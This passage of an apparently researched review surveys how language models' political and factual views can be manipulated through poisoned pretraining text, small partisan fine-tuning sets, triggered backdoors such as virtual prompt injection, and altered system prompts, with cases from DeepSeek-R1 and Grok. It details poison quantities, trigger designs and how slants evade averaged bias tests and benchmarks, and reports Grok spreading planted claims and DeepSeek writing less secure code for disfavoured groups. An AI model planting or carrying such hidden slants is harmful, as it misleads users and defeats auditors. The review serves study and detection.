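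Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a more worrying result. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data containing 0.1% planted text, then fine-tuned them in two stages, first on good answers and then on human preferences between answers. The planted text made 50 product comparisons and 50 factual comparisons, always favouring a chosen product or the false answer. After both stages, the models' answers still favoured the planted side more often than clean models' answers did. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

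Zhang and colleagues also tested three behaviours that appear only after a trigger. Producing gibberish and repeating the user's prompt survived fine-tuning, but bypassing the model's safety training did not. The paper's best-known figure, that poisoning can persist when only 0.001% of the data is planted, comes from the gibberish test alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test product preferences or false facts at that level.

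The two teams measured preferences in almost the same way, so it is not obvious why the effect lasted in one study and mostly faded in the other. They used different fine-tuning data, and Zhang and colleagues stopped pretraining at about 5% of a full OLMo run. Either difference could matter, but neither study varied the fine-tuning enough to find the cause. The largest model in Graf and colleagues' study is also far smaller than a commercial chatbot.

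Model size may also affect triggered behaviours and general preferences differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a triggered behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning and became stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. One possible reason is that clean conversations never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning does little to correct the response to it. Fine-tuning can weaken a general preference more easily, because it can teach a model to answer any comparison more cautiously, including comparisons it has never seen.

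### Whether the number or the share matters

Pretraining corpora keep growing, so a fixed amount of planted text makes up a shrinking share of them. This protects the model if planted text must reach a certain share to work, but not if a certain number of documents is enough.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested planted documents on 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not succeed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a standard 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect did not weaken. In a smaller experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, success also depended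 mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on.

Other experiments show that a text's share of the training data can matter a great deal. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions, each up to 256 times, into two corpora, one of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and one of 500 billion. For the same number of copies, an 8-billion-parameter model generally memorised the texts less well when it trained on the larger corpus.

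The results may differ partly because Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus but kept the model the same size, whereas Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged both together. Larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. In *Hubble*, too, the larger of two models memorised texts from fewer copies. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about equally well.

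What the model has to learn probably matters as well. A trigger followed by gibberish is one simple association, and nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. A book passage contains many details, and the model could get any of them wrong. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme version of the harder task by mixing invented biographies with web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture. At 40%, it correctly answered about 80% of questions on them. In a longer run at 20%, the model saw each biography about 200 times and still learned almost nothing.

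Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Training reduces prediction errors across the whole mixture, and when biographies make up less than a certain share of it, storing them reduces those errors less than learning more about ordinary text does. This threshold falls as models grow. The shares in this experiment are hundreds of times larger than that of any planted text in the other studies, so we can infer little from the threshold about propaganda, which might repeat a single claim. The experiment does show that repetition alone does not always make a model store a text.

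The share also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean ones and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The loss of quality approximately followed a power law:

loss of quality ≈ C × (corrupted share)^a

The values of C and a changed with model size and training length. Under such a law, a tiny share of planted text does almost no general damage, so a few hundred documents could create a triggered behaviour without affecting an ordinary quality benchmark. The gibberish experiments by Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this, because their poisoned models wrote as fluently as clean ones when the trigger was absent.

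The effect of planted text can depend as much on when it appears in training as on how much of it there is. In *Hubble*, models forgot text that appeared only in the first quarter of pretraining and remembered text from the last quarter especially well. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. An outsider who plants text on the web does not choose when a model will train on it. In most poisoning experiments, researchers scatter the planted documents evenly through the data, so the attacker does not face this problem.

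### Competing with what a model already knows

A false claim about a familiar subject differs from a trigger because the training data also contains many statements of the truth. The success of planting such a claim may depend on the planted text's share of everything written on that subject, rather than its share of the whole corpus.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied that share directly. They took finished Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and continued pretraining them on statements about 52 well-known facts, some true and some false. Their measure of what a model "believes" compares the probabilities of two answers:

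preference = log P(correct answer) − log P(false answer)

If a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Marseille" 0.2, its preference for Paris is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If training swaps the two probabilities, the preference becomes −1.1, and the belief counts as flipped.

When 10% of the statements were false, the models chose the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. At 50% they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and at 90% or more the figure exceeded 55% for every model. Even at 50%, most answers did not flip to the false one, presumably because the models had already been trained on years of accurate text. A model's preferences stayed stable for a long stretch of training and then changed quickly. Some of this abruptness may come from the measure, which counts a flip only when the false answer overtakes the correct one, even if the gap had been closing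 gradually.

The errors partly carried over to other languages. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, correct answers became rarer too, but the models gave unclear answers more often than the planted one. Similarly, in Waight and colleagues' Llama experiment, Chinese state news changed answers in English less than those in Chinese.

Churina and colleagues trained their models only on statements about these facts, which no developer would do in a real update. The training caused other damage, including a sharp drop in commonsense reasoning. Late in training, the models' explanations of their false answers broke down into repeated fragments. The results are therefore better evidence about how a repeated falsehood displaces a fact than about how much planted text an attacker would need in practice.

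### From brands and facts to politics

None of these pretraining experiments planted a political ideology. They tested gibberish, a switch of language, computer commands, preferences between companies, and facts with a known answer. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) shifted a model's politics in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, but through fine-tuning. The closest evidence from pretraining is the scripted-news experiment of Waight and colleagues. Their model had been trained on little Chinese before, and the articles came last in its training, so an outsider scattering comments across the web would find it much harder to influence a model.

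A broad political leaning is probably harder to plant than a preference for Citroën. The web contains few direct comparisons of two car makers but a great deal of argument about immigration, taxation and abortion. Left-leaning documents alone made up 4.2% of the Dolma sample that Ceron and colleagues examined, so a few hundred extra documents on either side would barely change the balance. If the results for facts carry over to opinions, the planted texts would have to make up a large part of the training text on an issue. A leaning also involves many issues, and shifting a model on one may not shift it on the others.

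Fine-tuning might remove a planted political view or leave it in place. Some developers deliberately train their models to treat political sides evenly, which might remove such a view more thoroughly than training on ordinary conversations removed a preference for Boeing. But Ceron and colleagues found that the stances OLMo 2 had after pretraining persisted through later training. Those stances reflected a slant across a vast number of documents, while a planted view would appear in far fewer.

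Planted opinions have an advantage over planted false facts because the rest of the corpus has no settled answer to reinforce. They also pass through filters and paraphrasing as ordinary prose. Narrow political subjects may be more vulnerable than broad ones. A minor candidate, a local referendum or a dispute in a small country may have only a few pages written about it, so a modest number of planted texts could form a large share of the total. Graf and colleagues expect languages with little text online to be more exposed for the same reason. Nobody has yet tested this by planting partisan text on such a subject and following it through pretraining and fine-tuning.

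## Fine-tuning on small partisan datasets

A view planted in pretraining data competes with all the other web text on the same subject. Fine-tuning avoids most of that competition. In several experiments, training on at most a few hundred question-answer pairs substantially shifted a model's political leaning, even on subjects the examples didn't mention.

One reason a small dataset can be enough is that the model has already learned both sides' arguments in pretraining. It has processed many articles for and against gun control, for example, and can imitate either kind. Fine-tuning only has to change which position it gives by default. Graham and colleagues showed this with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, by putting five right-leaning answers about economics into its instructions without training it. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), its answers to new economics questions moved 0.21 to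 the right. Training it on the full set of 200 answers moved them 0.26.

The form and timing of the data matter too. A fine-tuning example looks like a real conversation, so it trains the model directly on the behaviour that users will see. The dataset is small enough to train on several times, and it contains no opposing views. Fine-tuning also has an advantage over earlier training because it comes last.

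Anyone can fine-tune a model with public weights on partisan data, and some companies let customers fine-tune their commercial models. This creates a private copy and does not change the public chatbot. To influence other people, a manipulator would have to persuade them to use the copy or get partisan examples into the developer's own fine-tuning data.

### Training on one topic, testing on six

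In 2024, Chen and colleagues ran the experiment that drew attention to the problem, mainly using Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are now long out of date. They first built a dataset called IdeoINST. GPT-4 used Pew survey questions as a starting point to write about 6,000 questions on six American topics: crime and guns, the economy and inequality, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. It then wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each, without naming a side. The researchers published the questions but withheld the answers to make misuse harder.

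The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for every combination of topic and political side, using about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs per copy. To keep the topics separate, they removed any training question that also touched on one of the other five topics. They then tested every copy on all six topics and used GPT-4 to label the answers.

The table shows what happened when the training data contained only right-leaning answers about race. The figures are the bias score S, from −1 (left) to +1 (right), calculated from the shares that Chen and colleagues report.

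| Test topic | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | −0.06 | +0.39 | −0.11 | +0.83 |
| Economy and inequality | −0.66 | +0.68 | −0.78 | +0.84 |
| Gender and sexuality | −0.78 | +0.12 | −0.85 | +0.45 |
| Immigration | −0.02 | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.78 |
| Race | −0.83 | +0.51 | −0.82 | +0.69 |
| Science | 0.00 | +0.16 | −0.52 | +0.35 |

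After training on questions about race, with none about the economy, GPT-3.5 moved 1.62 points out of a possible 2 on the economy, slightly more than it moved on race. Llama-2 moved less on every topic, and hardly at all on immigration.

The spread was somewhat irregular. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2 on right-leaning answers about immigration, its score on immigration rose to +0.88, but its score on crime and guns shifted left, from −0.06 to −0.25. Training on left-leaning answers had more uniform results, perhaps because both models already leaned left.

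### How little data was enough

The researchers trained Llama-2 on smaller samples about gender to find out how much data was needed to produce the effect, and tested it on the economy, race and immigration. A hundred left-leaning examples moved its scores on the economy and race close to −1, and five hundred moved them little further. A hundred right-leaning examples moved both scores well to the right, and larger samples moved them further.

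Immigration was the exception. The original model scored about zero on it, and 100 left-leaning examples moved the score to roughly −0.7, but 100 right-leaning examples hardly changed it. Chen and colleagues describe the original stance as neutral, but only 2% of the answers were neutral. The score was near zero because the 50% that leaned left and the 48% that leaned right cancelled out.

The training answers may explain why the right-leaning examples had so little effect. When GPT-4 classified the answers it had written about gender, it labelled 98% of the left-leaning ones as left, but only 43% of the right-leaning ones as right and about half of them as neutral. Such mild answers can move a strongly left-leaning model towards the middle, which counts as a large shift to the right, but they shift a model whose score is already zero much less.

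A developer's fine-tuning data would normally contain mostly ordinary requests, so the researchers also mixed 1,000 partisan examples with the 52,000 in Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The model's leaning still shifted substantially, although only about 2% of the examples were partisan. Dilution probably helped so little because the ordinary requests didn't contradict the partisan examples.

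Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to manipulate, since GPT-3.5 shifted most and the much smaller GPT-2-XL least. But these models differ in much more than size. The only close comparison is between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, where the larger version, which already leaned left, shifted more to the right but less to the left.

### The Political Compass check

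GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also graded the results, so a fine-tuned model might simply have picked up phrases that GPT-4 classifies as partisan. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models the Political Compass, a set of human-written statements, and scored the responses in two ways that did not involve GPT-4.

With the test's own scoring, left-leaning training moved both models towards the libertarian left and right-leaning training moved them towards the authoritarian right, whichever topic the training covered. The second method, which used Claude 3 Sonnet as the grader, gave less consistent results. Right-leaning training moved GPT-3.5 by 0.63 to 0.89, depending on the topic, but Llama-2 by only 0.03 to 0.34. The 0.03 came from the copy of Llama-2 trained on race, which had moved 0.72 on average on the dataset's own questions. The check is therefore convincing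 except for right-leaning training of Llama-2, where it is weak.

Chen and colleagues list other limits. They manipulated few models, used American definitions of left and right, relied on a language model to judge ideology, and sorted a continuous spectrum into three categories. They also did not model how partisan data would get into a real developer's training set, whether through an attacker or careless annotators. Their standard request told the models to take a side, so the scores do not measure how often the models would do so without being told to.

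### Newer models and finer distinctions

In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the fine-tuning with the same dataset on four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and found the spread across topics in all of them.

Graham and colleagues went further by removing the overt politics. Their 200 training answers discussed technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base, in dry academic prose. They named no party or politician and avoided social issues. Fine-tuning on right-leaning versions nevertheless moved GPT-4.1 0.19 to the right, averaged over ten unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and health, and left-leaning versions moved it 0.17 to the left. On the smaller Gemma 3, the shifts were only 0.04 and 0.09. Neither study tested models trained to reason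 at length before answering, which now include most leading systems.

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to train models towards five positions rather than just left or right: Progressive-Left, Left-Wing, Center, Right-Wing and Conservative-Right. Much of their data came from American politicians' recorded statements. They scored each politician from 0 (left) to 1 (right) based on which members of Congress sponsor one another's bills. They added party manifestos, bill summaries and exercises in ranking statements, and trained Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B first towards a broad political side and then towards a particular position.

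The extremes separated clearly. On the Political Compass's economic axis, which runs from −10 to 10, prompting the original models to take a position put Progressive-Left 2.4 points to the left of Center, and fine-tuning widened the gap to 7.4 points. Neighbouring positions were much harder to tell apart. Progressive-Left and Left-Wing differed by about one point and Right-Wing and Conservative-Right by about two, and both gaps could be due to chance. Also naming the position in the fine-tuned models' prompts made little difference.

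In a third test, Paschalides and colleagues prompted the models to decide whether to co-sponsor each of 1,000 bills, then scored them as if they were members of Congress. Real Progressive-Left members averaged 0.11 and real Left-Wing members 0.25. The Llama-3 models fine-tuned for these positions scored 0.26 and 0.28, so both resembled the Left-Wing members. The original Llama-3, only instructed to be Progressive-Left, scored 0.11. The other two models showed the same pattern for that position. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning generally outperforms prompting, but prompting was more accurate for the Progressive-Left position in this test. The test prompt gave the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could do fairly well by following party labels.

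Training on plain political text, without questions and answers, has received less attention. In *Propaganda is All You Need*, Kronlund-Drouault (2024) trained GPT-2 on Trotskyist writing and measured distances between the numerical representations of words. "Fascism" and "capitalism" moved much closer together, and "communism" and "authoritarianism" moved apart. Kronlund-Drouault suspects that such training changes a model more deeply than training on preferred answers, which may act more like an instruction to play a role. The evidence for this is thin, since Kronlund-Drouault calls the word pairs "cherry-picked" and distances between words don't show what a model would answer.

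### A worldview or a style

Fine-tuning a model on answers about race can also change what it writes about taxes. One explanation is that the model has learned which opinions go together. In its pretraining text, Americans who oppose gun control also tend to favour lower taxes, so fine-tuning on one of these views makes the other more likely. Another explanation is that the model has learned a manner of writing, such as appeals to merit and personal responsibility, and applies it to other questions. A grader would then rate its answers as right-wing even if the model had no consistent position.

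Multiple-choice questionnaires help separate the two, because a choice between "agree" and "disagree" leaves no room for partisan phrasing. Graham and colleagues gave their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 the Political Compass and the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties. Besides the economics answers, they fine-tuned on two sets of 100 short exchanges about music, one expressing a preference for country and the other for pop, indie and hip-hop. Negative scores on the Compass are left-wing on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

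| Training data | Economic axis | Social axis | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8.4 | −8.1 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | −4.0 | −6.6 | Greens |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational tone | +1.4 | −6.0 | FDP (free-market liberal) |
| Balanced economics, academic tone | −3.5 | −5.7 | Greens |
| Left-leaning economics, academic tone | −10.0 | −9.5 | Die Linke (left) |
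| Country music | +3.4 | +6.1 | AfD (far right) |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | −9.6 | −8.8 | Die Linke (left) |

The music results are hard to explain as copied style. The model trained on country music agreed with the AfD 89% of the time, up from 24%, although a recommendation of Johnny Cash doesn't show how to answer a German question about policy. The model seems to have inferred what sort of person recommends country music and then answered as that person would. However, the training exchanges expressed some values, since one recommends songs for children whose lyrics "aren't filthy".

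In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic text. A random Republican passage scored higher along this direction than a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the direction while the model was writing systematically changed the output.

Zhang and colleagues compared left- and right-trained copies of each model and looked for neurons, the network's small computing units, whose activity differed between them. About 4% differed on all six topics. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from a right-trained model into the original moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected that topic. When the researchers froze the shared neurons during fine-tuning, their measure of unwanted spread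 in Llama-3.1-8B fell by about a third, from an average of 0.63 to 0.42. (The 20% in the paper's summary appears to be the absolute drop of 0.21.) Most of the spread remained, so the shared neurons can't fully explain it.

Other results fit a coherent worldview less well. Graham and colleagues wrote balanced economics answers as a control, but training on them moved GPT-4.1 slightly further right on the Compass than training on right-leaning answers in the same academic tone. The balanced answers also produced the larger rightward shift in Gemma 3. Much of the apparent effect of right-wing arguments may therefore come from training on academic economics of any kind. Only the conversational versions differed clearly. The model trained on the right-leaning version moved closer to Republicans on American survey questions, while the one trained on the balanced version stayed where it was.

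Fine-tuning also seems to make a model more likely to express extreme views in general. Graham and colleagues asked leading questions meant to draw out such views and graded the answers from 0 to 1. After training on right-leaning economics, GPT-4.1's score on the right-wing questions rose from 0.09 to 0.28. Its score on the left-wing questions, which invited answers such as support for revolutionary violence, rose by about as much, from 0.11 to 0.31. A consistent shift to the right would not explain the second increase.

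In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) reports a clearer failure of the worldview explanation. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, expecting the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' political answers changed considerably, but in much the same way. Their answers were more supportive of both gun rights and abortion than the original model's, and when Terry asked them to explain their answers, they often contradicted themselves. Fine-tuning may mainly have taught them to state opinions, which the original model avoided.

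The sports data consisted only of team names, whereas the music data included attitudes and sometimes reasons. Perhaps a model needs this extra information to infer a political identity. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this is only a guess.

The evidence supports a modest version of the worldview explanation, in which models learn during pretraining which views belong together, and fine-tuning on some of them can bring out the rest. This doesn't mean that the model holds reasoned convictions. Graham and colleagues also asked about literal directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 chose right 45% of the time before fine-tuning, 49% after fine-tuning on right-leaning economics and 36% after fine-tuning on left-leaning economics. Political views have no bearing on which way to turn, so at least part of the spread beyond economics comes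 from associations between words.

### Slant that nobody intended

If dry answers about tax policy can shift a model's views on criminal justice, annotators could also shift its views by accident. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it, since GPT-4 wrote all their partisan answers. They found, however, that training on Alpaca alone, which they had chosen as neutral, moved Llama-2 to the left.

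Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that a company might well commission. It contained about 50 answers to questions about hiring, performance reviews and office policy, in the voice of a human-resources consultant who explains individual problems in terms of systems and fairness. Training on these answers moved the model 0.15 to the left on unrelated political subjects, about 90% as far as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did. Right-leaning advice on practical finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, had about three quarters of the effect of the academic right-leaning set.

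A language model wrote those answers too, but human writing has a similar effect. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on text copied word for word from think tanks' question-and-answer pages and glossaries. Text from the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and the Tax Foundation moved the model 0.07 to the right, while text from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress moved it 0.11 to the left. These texts were openly political and covered different subjects, so the sizes of the shifts aren't comparable with each other or with the economics results.

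None of this measures the slant of real annotation teams. A large developer employs many annotators, whose leanings partly cancel out unless most of them share a background or the written guidelines favour one way of framing an issue. Santurkar and colleagues found that human feedback moves models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income groups. This suggests that the leanings don't fully cancel out, but it does not show whether the annotators, the guidelines or something else was responsible.

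Reading the examples one at a time is unlikely to reveal the problem, because the economics and workplace answers were factually defensible and all of them passed OpenAI's moderation check for fine-tuning data. Putting a few examples in a prompt is a quick but incomplete way to preview the effects of training. Left-leaning economics examples correctly predicted a shift to the left on other subjects, but right-leaning ones produced almost no shift on most of the subjects that moved considerably after training. A company that fine-tunes a model for human resources would therefore have to test the finished model on subjects like policing and climate, which it would otherwise have no reason to ask about.

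## Hidden instructions in training data and system prompts

When fine-tuning a model on tax policy also changes its answers on criminal justice, anyone who tests enough subjects can notice. A manipulator who wants to avoid detection would prefer a slant that appears on only one subject. Researchers call this a backdoor. Its trigger can be a rare word that ordinary users would never type, but a subject is a more useful trigger for political purposes, because everyone who asks about a certain politician unknowingly activates the slant.

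Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, define this kind of slant as a difference between two probabilities:

shift = P(slanted answer when the subject comes up) − P(slanted answer when it doesn't)

Suppose a model gives hostile answers to 80% of questions about one senator and to 5% of similar questions about other people. The shift is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. A model that is equally hostile to every politician has a shift of zero, even if it is biased in other ways.

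Ordinary tests of political bias can easily miss a large shift on a single subject. They use a fixed list of questions, so a trigger outside the list does not affect the result. Even when a trigger is on the list, averaging can hide its effect. OpenAI's evaluation covers 100 topics, so a rise from 0 to 0.5 in the score on one topic would raise the average by only 0.005.

The behaviour may also depend on a combination of conditions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. The refusals may have been company policy rather than manipulation, but a tester working only in English would have missed most of them.

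### Virtual prompt injection

In the best-known demonstration, *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer questions on a chosen subject as if someone had attached an instruction to portray that subject negatively. No such instruction appears in the user's question or in the training data. The model learns to do this from training examples that pair ordinary questions about the subject with slanted answers.

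Yan and colleagues used Alpaca, a version of the first Llama fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. They replaced 1% of those examples with poisoned ones about Joe Biden, OpenAI or abortion, training a separate copy for each subject. They then asked each copy 200 new questions about its subject and had ChatGPT judge the sentiment of the answers. For comparison, they also explicitly told the original Alpaca to be negative.

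| Subject | Negative answers, original model | Original model with an open instruction | Model trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 11% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6% | 21% | 72% |
| Abortion | 10% | 25.5% | 32% |

The hidden instruction had a stronger effect than the open one, partly because Alpaca was not very good at following instructions. A more capable OpenAI model given the same open instruction answered negatively about as often as the poisoned copies did. The figures are well below 100%, possibly because some questions, such as whose vice president Biden was, are hard to answer with a slant.

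When poisoned data made up only 0.1% of the examples, 40% of answers about Biden were negative. Abortion was the hardest subject to shift. Yan and colleagues suggest that this is because the pretraining data already contained a lot of argument about abortion, but much less about OpenAI.

The poisoned copies scored about as well as the original on general requests, and their answers on comparable subjects barely changed, but their answers about the chosen subject got worse. The average quality rating that GPT-4 gave to answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. A tester would have had to ask about Biden to notice the drop, and Yan and colleagues found the bias in individual answers hard to recognise without consulting other sources.

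The partisan examples that Chen and colleagues mixed into Alpaca's data had a much wider effect than the payloads about a single politician or company, perhaps because disliking one politician or company implies little about other political questions. A payload about a person may therefore be easier to confine than one about an ideology, but neither study tested this directly.

### When the developer is the manipulator

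Yan and colleagues mainly considered an outsider who slips examples into an honest developer's data. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) considered a dishonest developer who can poison any amount of the fine-tuning data and then releases the model for download. They tested several kinds of backdoor on Llama-2, an old model, using the same three subjects. GPT-5-nano rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1.

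The original model scored 0.13. Training it with Yan and colleagues' method raised the score to as much as 0.53, while its result on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, stayed at 0.46. A company that chose the model for its MMLU result would have had no warning of the change. The most negative model, which scored 0.61 on Biden, would have been easier to detect because it got only 0.21 on MMLU, less than it would have got by guessing.

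Attempts to make the model more favourable hardly worked. The best one lowered the negativity score from 0.13 to 0.10. The original answers were already positive, so there was little room for improvement, and the same was true of Alpaca's answers about Biden and OpenAI. Yan and colleagues raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73%, so praise is not always harder to plant than criticism. The difficulty probably depends on how positive the model's answers already are.

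### Clean data that activates a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean training data can, in some cases, strengthen a payload. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for a list included the same user name. After this training, the model never answered in German. When they added ordinary lists requested under other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the original name appeared, and never if it didn't.

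Clarke and colleagues attribute this to what the model can learn from each dataset. The name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so these examples don't show which of the two goes with German. The model mostly associates German with the task, and this association has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the hidden German influence. They rule out the task as the source of the German, so the model associates German with the name instead.

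The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. Training on archaic bird names made Qwen3-8B write like someone from the nineteenth century in 8.1% of its answers when the trigger was present, and adding modern bird names to the training data raised this to 71.9%. In another experiment, adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or otherwise misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%. The clean data generally had to resemble the poisoned data, as general instruction data had a much weaker effect or none.

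A developer who tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create a backdoor by mixing the dataset with similar data of their own. How often this would happen in practice is unknown. Clarke and colleagues built the datasets themselves and, apart from a simple image classifier, used only two small open-weight models. Most runs trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole model. With enough poisoned examples, one model learned the German behaviour without any clean data.

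None of these experiments concerned politics, but Clarke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Keshavs that planted a triggered political bias in Qwen3.5-9B. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes training that made several models express more love for Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. The reverse, more love for Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism, did not work, so an attacker cannot assume that every pairing of trigger and opinion will succeed.

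### Political trigger words and DeepSeek's code

Researchers planted all of these backdoors on purpose. There is a possible case in a widely used model, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code it writes. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each given with 121 versions of a system prompt that said whom the code was for. CrowdStrike ran every combination five times and had another model grade the security of the code. The grader identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of a sample that a person had also checked.

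When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43% in relative terms, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%.

Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking results, because CrowdStrike gives no separate figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. The concern is fair, since each version of the prompt produced at most 250 answers, and among 121 versions a few would probably exceed the baseline by about five points by chance. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but readers cannot judge the typical size of the effect without the separate figures.

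In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It sometimes drafted a detailed plan in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the model itself. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so the refusals probably result from deliberate training, or at least from training to avoid such subjects.

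CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and considers a side effect more plausible. Training on the Communist Party's values may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and this association then affected unrelated work. Researchers have seen similar effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, presented CrowdStrike's findings as part of a combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

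TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports another possibility, that the training data contained worse code from some regions. This might account for Tibet, but it explains the Falun Gong result less well, since Falun Gong is not a region. Tom's Hardware reports that 42.1% of the code was flawed when the request came on behalf of Islamic State, which most governments oppose, so the effect extends beyond China's particular political concerns.

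The evidence favours a side effect rather than sabotage, though not conclusively. A saboteur would want working code with a hidden flaw, but one of CrowdStrike's examples was not valid code, and frequent refusals would alert the intended victims. As Min and colleagues caution, behaviour alone cannot establish which explanation is correct.

### Altered system prompts

An insider can manipulate a model more simply by editing its system prompt. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat cites a question about why business software is hard to replace.

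xAI, Grok's developer, said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and bypassed the company's review process. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) confirms this account and reports that xAI had reversed the change by the next day. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its checks on employees and monitor answers around the clock. It did not say who made the change, what text was added or how it got past review. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is not independent evidence.

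People noticed the payload because it also affected answers to questions on other subjects. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer users would have seen it, and those who did might have taken it for Grok's usual answer.

Users had discovered a narrower change three months earlier because they could read Grok's prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI then removed the instruction. According to Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

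An instruction can do damage without being an attack. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI blamed an outdated instruction that led the bot to copy the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. That month xAI also found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. Software developer Simon Willison recorded xAI's explanation that the model had reasoned from knowing which company made it. xAI responded by changing the system prompt, so a system prompt can also counteract a slant that nobody wrote into it.

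### Access, persistence and detection

| | Payload in training data | Payload in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who can insert it | Data suppliers, annotators, the developer, or anyone who shares an altered copy of the model | The operator's staff, or an intruder with the same access |
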